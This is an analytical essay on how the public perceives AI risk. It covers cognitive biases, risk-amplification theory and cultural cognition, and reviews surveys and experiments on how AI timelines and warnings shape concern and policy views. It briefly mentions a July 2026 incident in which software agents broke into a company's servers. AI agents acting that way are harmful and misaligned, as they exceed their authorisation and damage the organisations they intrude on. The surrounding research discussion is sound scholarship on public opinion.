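The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge something by their general feeling about it instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. The more they like a technology, the safer and more useful they tend to think it is. They therefore tend to rate a technology as less risky if they consider it beneficial, although high benefit and high risk often go together, as with a powerful drug that has serious side effects. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this inverse relationship as a consistent pattern in research on subjects from nuclear energy to genetically modified food.

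AI seems to fit the pattern. In a correlational study, Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw more social risk in AI tended to see less social value in it. The affect heuristic would produce this result, but the correlation doesn't prove that feelings came first. A person could read about an AI system that misdiagnoses patients and reasonably conclude that it is both risky and of little use.

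A German survey shows how closely people's overall verdict follows these two judgements. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave a representative sample of 1,100 people short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". Some of the 71 statements were more speculative, such as those about AI acting morally or seeing humans as a threat. Participants each rated a random 15 statements, so each statement had about 230 raters. They judged how likely each statement was to come true, how risky and useful it would be, and whether it was good or bad overall.

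Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4 percent of the variation in people's overall verdicts on the statements. Benefit counted for more, with a standardised weight of 0.71 compared with −0.50 for risk. How likely people thought a statement was to come true had no significant relation to the verdict. The 96.4 percent is so high because the analysis compares the statements' average ratings. Averaging over some 230 people removes most individual differences, so the averages can be predicted more accurately than any one person's opinion.

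If the German result holds for warnings, persuading people that powerful AI is coming won't make them think worse of it unless they also change their minds about how harmful or useful it will be. But the analysis used ratings of risk to the respondent personally, because Brauner and colleagues left out their question about harm to society, and most of the warnings of 2026 were about society or the whole species.

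### What comes easily to mind

People also judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine an example, a shortcut that psychologists call availability. It often works because common events are easier to remember, but it misleads people when an event is memorable for some other reason. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) notes that news media cover rare and dramatic deaths far more than ordinary ones, and that people's estimates of the main causes of death are related to that coverage.

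The availability heuristic should make people complacent about a disaster that has never happened, because they have no examples to recall. But films have supplied examples for AI, and most of them feature robots. In a British survey that Brauner and colleagues summarise, a quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots, and only about half could give a plausible definition of it. Someone who pictures a killer robot may find the danger vivid, or may dismiss it because it reminds them of a film. That image does not resemble the July 2026 incident in which software agents broke into a company's servers.

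In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked 1,330 American adults how concerned they were about eight possible results of further AI development (*Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, 2025). Respondents were most concerned about fake photos and audio meant to influence an election, with almost 40 percent "extremely concerned" and another 18 percent "very concerned". Calls or messages that trick people into giving up personal data ranked second, with just over half very or extremely concerned. The figure was 32 percent for a robot recommending cancer treatment and below 30 percent for robots caring for the elderly.

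Availability would explain this order well, since a presidential election was six months away and most Americans had presumably received a scam call at some point. Common sense would explain it too, because it is reasonable to worry more about scams and fake images, which already existed, than about robot oncologists, which didn't. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how vivid a danger is while keeping its likelihood the same.

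### Why fast growth is hard to judge

Many warnings about AI rest on the claim that its abilities are growing exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. People tend to project this kind of growth as roughly a straight line, so their estimates are far too low. This error is called exponential growth bias.

If an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task it can manage doubles every four months, then after t months it can do tasks that take a person 2^(t/4) hours. Someone who sees the first doubling, from one hour to two, might expect the length to grow by another hour every four months.

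| Time from now | Doubling every four months | One more hour every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 months | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 10 hours |

The exponential and linear forecasts agree for the first four months and are still fairly close after a year. After three years, the exponential forecast gives 512 hours, about three months of full-time work, while the linear one gives little more than a working day. At one extra hour every four months, the system would need about 170 years to reach 512 hours, so a person who mistakenly expected linear growth would think a forecast of three years absurd. They would also have little warning, because a year before the system reached 512 hours it would have managed only 64.

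People who avoid the bias can still make a bad forecast. If the doubling time were seven months instead of four, the system would be able to do tasks of about 35 hours after three years, which is less than a week's work. Growth can also slow or stop. Even a correct forecast of task length wouldn't establish whether such a system could transform society, let alone destroy it.

It isn't clear that exponential growth bias shapes public opinion about AI. About half of Americans say AI is developing faster than they expected, as one would predict if they had assumed linear progress. But respondents to the 2023 AIMS survey gave very early dates for AGI, which doesn't fit the idea that the public always underestimates the pace.

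### How warnings grow or fade as they spread

People mostly learn about unfamiliar risks from others. Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why some dangers that experts consider minor cause a huge public reaction while some serious ones get little. They compared society to a stereo receiver. An event sends out signals, and "stations" (scientists, officials, news media, campaign groups, friends) pick them up, drop some parts, strengthen others and pass them on. They called this the social amplification of risk, although the signal can also get weaker. For example, Americans paid little attention to radon gas in their homes or to driving without seat belts, even though the deaths from both were well documented.

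The information people receive about a risk can increase their concern in four ways. Repeated stories draw attention to a danger even if the coverage is balanced, and open dispute between experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the problem. Dramatic presentation and symbols, such as a mushroom cloud in a story about nuclear energy, also add to concern. The public's reaction can then have wider effects. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania probably killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors around the world and more opposition to nuclear power.

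A small accident can cause widespread alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash may kill many people and cause little wider alarm, because people understand how trains go wrong. A minor accident in a system that seems new or poorly understood suggests that nobody is in control. Kasperson and colleagues include disputes between scientists in their list of events with high signal value. They also include resignations by officials on grounds of conscience, because the public may conclude that the managers are hiding the risks and cannot be trusted.

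This resembles the summer and autumn of 2026, with the Hugging Face breach, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the public quarrels between researchers. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about AI in daily life barely changed, even though one would expect such events to have sharply raised public concern. Perhaps most people had already made up their minds on that question, or the reaction showed up elsewhere, such as in what politicians did.

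The theory's main weakness is that it can explain any result after the event, because it allows for both amplification and attenuation. If the public reacts less than expected, someone could say that other stations weakened the signal. Kasperson and colleagues admitted as much in 1988, when they offered a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict particular reactions.

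There is some direct evidence that news media amplify worry about AI. Sanguinetti and Palomo, whose work Brauner and colleagues describe, scored newspaper headlines for "AI anxiety", the presentation of AI as opaque and acting outside human control. After ChatGPT launched, headlines about AI became more frequent and more negative, with regional papers driving the rise. Another group compared 27 Chinese and 30 American articles about the match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and found that the Chinese articles more often presented the program as unthreatening. That sample is small, and neither study shows how the coverage affected readers. But the AlphaGo comparison does show that media in different countries can present the same event differently.

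### Why the same facts can divide people

People also interpret the same information differently. Cultural cognition is the tendency to form beliefs about a danger that fit one's idea of a good society, and people can do this without being aware of it. Kahan writes in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* that "cultural values are cognitively prior to facts". A person who admires business and free markets has a reason to doubt that an industry is dangerous, because accepting the danger would justify restricting it. A person who blames industry for inequality finds it easier to believe that industry also poisons rivers.

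Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues tested cultural cognition on nanotechnology, a suitable subject because few Americans knew anything about it. Earlier polls had found that the few who did know about it liked it, and many researchers inferred that others would come to like it as they learned more. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) called this the "rational enlightenment" hypothesis. If cultural cognition was right, people would instead split according to their values.

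The experiment ran online from 14 to 28 December 2006 with 1,862 people from a commercial survey panel. Thirty questions measured each person's values on two scales. One ran from hierarchical (comfortable with differences in rank) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist to communitarian (putting the needs of the group first). About 1,500 people read only a short neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits and a paragraph on risks, in random order. The benefits included stronger materials, faster computers and new treatments for disease. The risks included harm from breathing in tiny particles and spying with invisible devices. Everyone then said whether the risks would be slightly or much greater than the benefits, or the reverse.

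The researchers compared separate groups, which avoids the risk that people asked both before and after reading will change their answer to look open-minded.

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) reported that the extra information did not make people more favourable on the whole. Compared with people who had read only the definition, hierarchical individualists who read both paragraphs were more inclined to see benefits, and egalitarian communitarians were more inclined to see risks. Knowledge also did not seem to explain why well-informed people liked nanotechnology, because people with individualist values were more likely both to have read about it and to approve of it.

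Split evenly into four types of values, the informed group would have had fewer than 90 people of each type, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each result. That is enough to detect a wide split but not to measure it precisely. People whose views diverged after reading the same text may also have been reasoning sensibly from different beliefs about the world. Someone who knows of past cases in which companies hid the dangers of their products, for example, has good reason to take the paragraph on risks seriously.

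Kahan and Rejeski describe two follow-up experiments by the same team. In one, the arguments about nanotechnology came from fictional policy experts. People tended to agree with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever side that expert took. People with different values disagreed less when they saw experts with values like theirs on both sides of the debate. At least in these experiments, then, cultural division was avoidable, and it depended partly on whether people could tell which cultural group an argument came from.

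In the other experiment, the researchers varied which use of nanotechnology they emphasised. When the text stressed consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit, and egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. A text that stressed pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. The researchers hoped that a text about companies making money by cleaning up the environment would appeal to everyone, but it didn't. Texts about using nanotechnology against alarming dangers, such as arsenic in drinking water or biological weapons, made nanotechnology itself seem riskier. The researchers think that anxiety about those dangers affected how people saw the technology. An AI company that promotes its models as a defence against engineered pandemics might run into the same problem, though a result about nanotechnology may not apply to AI.

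American opinion on AI has changed roughly as Kahan and colleagues would predict. Liberals and conservatives diverged on the risk of AI ending humanity only after 2023, as people heard more about AI, and they did so in the expected direction. But voters may also have been following their party leaders, and the labels "liberal" and "conservative" only roughly match the values that Kahan's team measured.

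### What predicts concern about AI

Two American surveys show in more detail who worries about AI. Palm and colleagues combined the eight concerns in their survey into one scale from 1 to 7, and the average score was 4.45. They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each characteristic of the respondents is linked to concern when the others stay the same.

General attitudes to technology mattered more than most personal characteristics. Palm and colleagues asked people how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. Each extra point of agreement was associated with 0.22 points more concern, a difference of 1.3 points between people who strongly agreed and those who strongly disagreed. Concern was lower among people who wanted Silicon Valley to have the freedom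 to innovate, those who thought science can overcome almost any problem, and those who used tools such as ChatGPT. Women scored 0.27 points higher than men, and religious people and those with higher incomes scored slightly higher too, but political party made no significant difference.

Some of this is nearly circular, because a person who says that scientists should foresee every problem before releasing more AI has more or less said that AI worries them. The scale also provides little information about catastrophe, since only one item goes beyond practical harms, and that item is about robots becoming conscious. The sample matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race, but it came from a commercial panel rather than random selection.

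The other survey, the 2023 round of AIMS, did ask about extinction. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers of 1,099 American adults surveyed between May and July 2023. It measures perceived risk as the average of four statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "AI is likely to cause human extinction" had the lowest average, 3.86, slightly below the midpoint of 4. Respondents rated harm to themselves lower (4.39) than harm to people in the United States (4.94) or to future generations (5.07).

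Bullock and colleagues then asked what predicts support for slowing AI down and for banning some advanced kinds of it, including AGI smarter than humans. Age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI explained only 6 to 8 percent of the differences in people's support. Adding trust raised this to 28 percent for slowing down and 20 percent for bans. Adding perceived risk raised both to 46 percent.

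| Predictor, with all others held equal | Support for slowing AI down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in governments to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | no clear link |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. On average, someone whose perceived risk is one standard deviation higher supports bans by 0.59 standard deviations more. No other factor was linked to nearly as large a difference.

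Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust government more are more likely to support regulation, which is true when other factors are held equal. Without those controls, people who had more trust in governments as a part of AI systems were *less* likely to support slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28), because they tended to trust AI companies and AI itself as well. The positive effect appears only when comparing people with the same level of trust in AI companies and AI itself. A campaign that raised trust in general, without changing how people see the companies, might therefore reduce support for a slowdown.

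Both surveys are correlational, and Bullock and colleagues say their data could not test causation. Perceived risk may lead people to support a ban, but people who dislike AI for another reason, such as fear for their jobs, may rate every risk as high and support every restriction. Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement, and nearly all the statements about risk and policy were worded in the same direction. The survey's heavy focus on the dangers of AI could also have influenced people's answers.

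Neither survey supports a simple version of cultural cognition. In AIMS, conservatives were somewhat more likely than liberals to support bans, the reverse of what a dislike of business restrictions would predict, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included perceived risk. In the 2024 data, party had no clear effect. If values were already dividing Americans over AI before 2025, party and ideology were poor indicators of it. The gap between men and women may be a better clue. Earlier American studies of other hazards found that white men worried less than everyone else, and traced this to a subset with strongly hierarchical and individualist values. A survey that measured these values directly could show whether the same is true of AI.

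Like these two surveys, the wider research shows much more about who is worried about AI than about what made them worried. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers research on AI built for specific tasks and identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as important factors. It also finds a lack of systematic research on how people come to see AI as risky.

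### What balanced information and discussion can change

Poll answers about AI are often first reactions, and people might think differently if they had time to learn about the subject. Deliberative polls test this. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, then give them briefing material that people on different sides have checked. The participants discuss it in small groups with a moderator, question experts, and answer the original survey again. Citizens' panels work similarly but are usually smaller and end with joint recommendations, so they are more useful for showing what a group could agree on than for measuring how far opinion moved.

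Kahan's experiments suggest that the choice of experts matters as much as the briefing material. Participants' opinions moved further apart when they read balanced paragraphs on their own, but closer together when they saw people with values like theirs on both sides. For AI, this would mean inviting both critics of big business who doubt the risk of extinction and free-market enthusiasts who take it seriously. But the experts in Kahan's study were fictional, participants did not discuss the issue, and the survey behind the first experiment took only about ten minutes. Kahan and Rejeski call for field trials with real experts and scientific data before anyone relies on the method.

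Discussion could also make things worse by hardening views. Kasperson and colleagues expected this from conversations among friends and co-workers, who tend to share a general outlook. A random sample brings together people who would not normally talk to each other, which is the main reason to hope for a different result. Participants may also want to please the organisers after a weekend as their guests, the same problem that led Kahan's team to use separate groups. A good deliberative poll therefore also surveys a similar sample who did not take part, once at the start and once at the end. If their opinions shift as well, the news probably caused the change, not the discussion.

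The topic participants discuss limits what the results can show. People who spend two days discussing AI in hospitals may come to view AI more favourably because they have learned about a familiar use with clear benefits and human doctors in charge. That change would be very weak evidence of how they would judge superintelligence after the same amount of thought. To learn that, organisers would have to present the disputed claims about advanced AI, including when it might arrive, and let participants question people who disagree about them.

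## What happens when people are told AI will arrive sooner

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment about jobs to test whether a nearer date makes people worry more about AI and want governments to act. Campaigners who put a year on their warnings usually assume it does. Naming an earlier year made little difference to what participants thought, though the experiment could have missed modest effects. Participants also hardly changed their own forecasts after reading those of experts, so the result doesn't show how people would react if they came to believe a near date.

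### Why a near date might matter

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory to explain how psychological distance, or how remote an event feels, changes the way people think about it. An event can feel remote because it is far off in time or space, affects people unlike oneself, or is unlikely to happen. People picture a distant event in outline and a near one in detail. Someone moving house next year thinks about a fresh start, while someone moving on Saturday thinks about boxes and a van.

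Trope and Liberman also argue that these kinds of distance are linked, so an event that feels closer in one way tends to feel closer in the others. A near date could therefore make powerful AI seem more likely and more personal. A simpler reason to expect an effect is that people generally care less about a loss the later it will come. A 50-year-old has little reason to worry about losing her job to AI in 2060, because she will have retired by then.

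It is less clear that a near date should make people support a remedy. Trope and Liberman argue that people thinking about the distant future give more weight to whether a goal is desirable, and that practical difficulties matter more to them as the time gets closer. A voter might like the idea of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) in 2060, but ask who would pay for it if it had to start next year. So a near date could make people more worried but less supportive of a policy.

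### Menon and Zhang's experiment

Menon, of the University of California, Merced, and Zhang, of Syracuse University, surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts expect advances in machine learning and robotics to replace human workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The date given for this "transformative AI" was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth, a control group, received no timeline.

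Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation, funding for job retraining and more money for AI research.

Being told that AI would arrive sooner generally did not increase people's concern about job loss or their support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation, according to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups who had read a text, they found more concern about unemployment caused by technology than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences. Neither the abstract nor the university's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to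 AI* (2025), gives effect sizes, though the press release calls the pooled increase "modest".

The pooled result doesn't show that giving a date makes people more concerned. Unless the control group read the same prediction without a year, the other groups also learned that experts expect AI to replace nurses and software engineers, and that alone could have raised their concern.

Accounts of the results conflict on whether an earlier date increased worry. UC Merced's press release opens by saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. It later says that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about distant ones, and that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. The abstract deserves more weight than the opening of a press release because it is the researchers' own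 summary in a peer-reviewed journal. The accounts would be consistent if all three texts raised worry a little compared with the control group, but only the 2060 text's effect was statistically significant.

ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 text caused more worry than the 2026 text. That doesn't follow from the 2060 text being the only one with a significant effect. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.08 (these figures are invented). If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the standard error of a difference between two groups was about 0.057 standard deviations (√(1/610 + 1/610)). The 2060 effect would then be 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the 2026 effect would be 1.4, which is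 not. But the difference between the two effects, 0.05, would be less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

The 2060 result could be due to chance. If none of the texts had any effect, comparing three groups with a control group would still produce at least one significant difference up to 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.95³). Menon and Zhang also measured several outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely.

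A more serious limit is that the texts barely changed what participants expected. According to UC Merced, people who read them predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but their views on when job losses would occur did not change meaningfully. Menon and Zhang therefore learned how people respond to reading a near date, but much less about how they respond to believing one, because the texts convinced few participants. Zhang's October 2024 talk on the work at the California Institute of Technology was accurately titled "Messaging About Different AI Development Timelines Fails to Change the Public's Policy Preferences", according to her Syracuse University page.

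Three experiments that Zhang ran before ChatGPT existed also found no effect on policy views. Telling people about workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre. Those experiments didn't compare near and distant dates, so something other than timing must explain their result.

### How large an effect they could have missed

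A small experiment can fail to find a real effect. Researchers usually want statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect if it exists, to be at least 80 percent. To meet this standard, the effect must be at least about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance at the 5 percent level, plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance).

For two groups of 610, such as the 2026 and 2060 groups, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.057, or about 0.16 standard deviations. For the 1,830 people who read any text against the 610 in the control group, the standard error is √(1/1,830 + 1/610) ≈ 0.047, and the smallest detectable effect is about 0.13 standard deviations. These figures assume that participants were split equally among the four groups. Menon and Zhang could have detected slightly smaller effects by adjusting for characteristics such as participants' age and education.

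On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 0.16 standard deviations is 8 percentage points. If the 2026 text had moved support for retraining from 50 to 55 percent, Menon and Zhang would probably have missed it, though a 5-point change would be big news in a poll. So the experiment makes it unlikely that an earlier date has a large effect on worry, but the effect could still be big enough for politicians to care about.

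If a near date changes policy views by making people worry more, the effect is even harder to detect. In the 2023 AIMS survey, people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher supported slowing AI down by 0.49 standard deviations more. Even on the generous assumption that this link is entirely causal, a near date that raised perceived risk by 0.16 standard deviations would raise support for a slowdown by only about 0.08 standard deviations (0.49 × 0.16), or 4 percentage points on an evenly divided question. Researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group to detect that reliably, four times as many as Menon and Zhang had. Finding no effect on policy views is therefore weak evidence that worry doesn't influence what people want from government.

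### Was 2026 too soon to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 text may have worried people more because it was more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is plausible, and it exposes a problem in applying construal level theory to forecasts. A near date makes an event closer in time but can make it seem less likely, and unlikely events feel remote. People will believe a mayor who says a bridge will close on Monday instead of next spring, but many will doubt an expert who says AI will replace nurses in two years instead of 36.

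Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. In this example, a source asserts a date 80 percent of the time when the date is right and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong. A reader thinks there is a 2 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive in 2026. In 1,000 such cases, the date would be right in 20, and the source would assert it in 16 of those. The date would be wrong in the other 980, and the source would assert it in 196. When the source asserts the date, the chance that it is right is therefore 16 ÷ (16 + 196), or about 7.5 percent. A second reader, who began at 50 percent, would end at 80 percent (400 ÷ 500).

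Both readers trust the source equally and reason correctly, but the first still thinks the forecast is almost certainly wrong. In practice, a sceptical reader's estimate may change even less, because an implausible claim also gives them reason to trust the source less. If the source would give this date 60 percent of the time when the date was right and 40 percent of the time when it was wrong, the first reader's estimate would rise only from 2 percent to 3 percent.

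Surveys conflict on when the public expects AGI, but answers to a narrower question give some evidence that people find short timelines hard to believe. A recent survey asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time, on tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

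The three groups barely disagreed about the near future. When the survey opened in April 2026, AI could manage tasks of 1.5 hours at that success rate. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, and the experts' was 3.4. If AI kept gaining 1.5 hours every eight months, it would reach eight hours in early 2029, so the public's date of 2037 suggests they expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Exponential growth bias alone could not explain so late a date, because the 2029 date already assumes straight-line growth. Perhaps many respondents doubted that AI could do long tasks at all, or had little idea what the question meant.

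Credibility still doesn't explain Menon and Zhang's 2060 result. ScienceBlog describes the outcome as worry about job loss within the next decade. A reader who fully accepted that AI will start replacing workers in 2060 should be less worried about losing work before 2034. Perhaps some readers took the text as good evidence that AI will eventually replace nurses and teachers, ignored the year and expected the first losses much earlier. This is a guess, and chance explains the result at least as well.

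The experiment can't show whether disbelief limited the forecasts' effect because, as UC Merced notes, Menon and Zhang did not test how the credibility of expert forecasts affects attitudes. Researchers could test this by asking participants for their own forecast before they read the text. If disbelief did limit the effect, the 2026 text should change attitudes much more among people who already thought AI was close.

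### Lessons from climate change and fear appeals

Climate campaigners made the same assumption long before AI campaigners did. Many thought people were slow to act because climate change seemed to concern polar bears and future generations, so they talked about local floods and heatwaves instead. Some survey evidence supported this approach. Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 1,822 people in Britain in 2010 and found that those who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned about it. But people may feel close to a danger because they are already concerned. Respondents who expected serious effects in developing countries, far from Britain, were also more prepared to act.

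A 2023 research review by Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute concluded that most people already see climate change as close, and that making it seem closer does not consistently lead to more action. In their abstract on UC Merced's site, Menon and Zhang connect their results to this wider literature, in which people who feel closer to a risk don't necessarily support policies against it. The comparison with AI is loose, because climate researchers have often varied the place instead of the date, and a flood in one's own region is easier to believe in than AI replacing teachers.

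Research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to change what people do by describing the harm they face, offers another explanation. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of why some fear appeals work and others fail. In her model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they lose interest. If it frightens them, they consider their perceived efficacy, which is whether they believe an available action would reduce the danger and that they can take it. Frightened people with high perceived efficacy try to reduce the danger, for example by giving up smoking. Those with low perceived efficacy try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

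In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with no message or a less frightening one. The effect was about twice as large when the message included a statement about efficacy. They found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. These findings support Witte's view that people need to know what they can do, but not his model's prediction that frightening them without a remedy makes things worse.

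A near date probably affects both judgements in Witte's model. It makes the threat more pressing and leaves less time for workers to retrain or for Congress to set up a new programme. Someone who read in March 2024 that AI would replace nurses in 2026 could reasonably have thought that no basic income would exist by then. Greater fear and less confidence that a response would work might cancel out, leaving support for the policy unchanged. Menon and Zhang's results fit this explanation, but fit simple disbelief just as well. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to vary both the date and whether the text describes a response that could work in time.

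The average effect in the meta-analysis may overstate how well warnings about AI would work. Most research on fear appeals concerns things people can do for themselves, such as seeing a doctor or wearing a seat belt. The most an ordinary citizen can do to make AI safe is support a policy that others would have to pass and enforce.

### Experiments that change something other than the date

Researchers have had more success in changing opinion when they varied what they told people AI would do. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Respondents were randomly assigned to a control group or to read one of three political statements about automation and AI: an optimistic one predicting higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimistic one predicting worse working conditions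 and fewer jobs, or a balanced one.

In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic statement were also 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view, although some may have repeated what they had just read.

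These effects are too small for Menon and Zhang's experiment to have detected reliably. With two groups of 610, it would have had roughly a 70 percent chance of detecting a 6.7-point effect and a 30 percent chance of detecting a 4-point one. Battiston and colleagues had over 3,000 people in their control group alone, so their study could detect smaller effects. The two studies therefore don't show that describing harm has an effect and giving a date doesn't.

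Each of their statements ended by promising policies, and the pessimistic one promised to protect workers. In Witte's terms, respondents read about both a threat and something politicians could do, which may be why they became keener on intervention. The effect on support for particular policies was less clear. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts. Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies, and people may have wanted the government to act on AI without favouring a basic income or any other policy they listed.

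Showing people what AI can already do may work better than telling them what it will do later. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as regulating AI and taxing automation, but not support for traditional redistribution. An accountant who watches a model do her accounts can see that AI could affect her without reading a forecast. The video makes AI seem closer in every respect, whereas a year given in a text changes only how soon it seems.

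Campaigners often don't distinguish between these kinds of distance when they call a harm "proximate". Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people engage less with warnings of extinction partly because they can't connect them to their own lives, and that concern rises when the subject is a proximate harm such as disruption to employment. Menon and Zhang's pooled result is also evidence that reading about job losses can raise concern, but their comparison between years gives no reason to think that an early date makes such a text more effective. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that people worry much more about AI's present risks than about future catastrophes, but the two differ in kind as well as in timing.

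A longer argument may change opinions more than a short text. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then challenged him with counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who took the same survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies face little outside interference, rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent.

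Most of the 89 people chose the same answer both times, and the change came mainly from those who knew less about the subject. The 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. The average estimate among the ten self-described experts fell by 4 points, although only two changed their answers.

The Harvard survey is weak evidence about the public. People who go to a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusually interested in the subject, and half of those surveyed arrived believing the risk was around 50 percent or more. About 180 people attended, so the results leave out half the audience, including 40 who answered only the first survey and may have been less impressed. There was no control group, the speaker and the moderator ran the study, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees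 may have felt pressure to report a higher risk. Everyone heard the same talk, so the event also didn't test the effect of a date.

Newer experiments will fill only part of the gap. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos in June 2026. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the third explains an unrelated idea in economics. They planned to measure support for redistribution and AI regulation, and whether people opt in to learning new skills, but not to vary how soon people are told AI will arrive. With about 500 people per video, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, slightly larger than the smallest difference Menon and Zhang could detect.

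*Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026) is a registered trial on how beliefs about technological progress relate to decisions about what to learn. It may come closer to testing the effect of timelines, but the public registration omits the design so that participants don't learn it. The planned end date was 30 September 2026. Decisions about learning would be a useful outcome to measure, because spending months on a course shows more commitment than reporting worry in a survey.

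### From jobs in 2024 to catastrophe in 2026

Menon and Zhang's participants read about losing work to machines, which has happened before and which governments can compensate people for. Compensation is no use against extinction, so the policies proposed to prevent it are different. In 2026 Coxon, Amodei and others wanted AI companies to coordinate, accept outside evaluators or slow down. Someone who sees no point in a basic income before 2060 might still want a slowdown if she thought the danger would arrive in 2030. She might also dismiss a warning about extinction even if she would take one about jobs seriously.

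Events since 2024 may also have changed how believable a near date is. The imaginary source described earlier asserts a date 80 percent of the time when the date is right and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong. A reader who gave a date a 2 percent chance would end at 7.5 percent after hearing that source assert it. If the Hugging Face breach and two years of better models had raised her starting estimate to 20 percent, the same forecast would take her to 50 percent. A text that had no visible effect in March 2024 could therefore have a large one in late 2026, even if people reason as they did before. No published experiment shows whether this has happened.

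People also encounter warnings differently now. Participants in the experiment read one text by unnamed experts in the middle of a survey. In September 2026, Americans could hear the same kind of claim several times in one week, from a researcher who had resigned, his former colleagues and the head of the company he left. Repetition could make a near date more credible, or people could grow tired of hearing it. The experiment can't show which, because participants read the warning only once.

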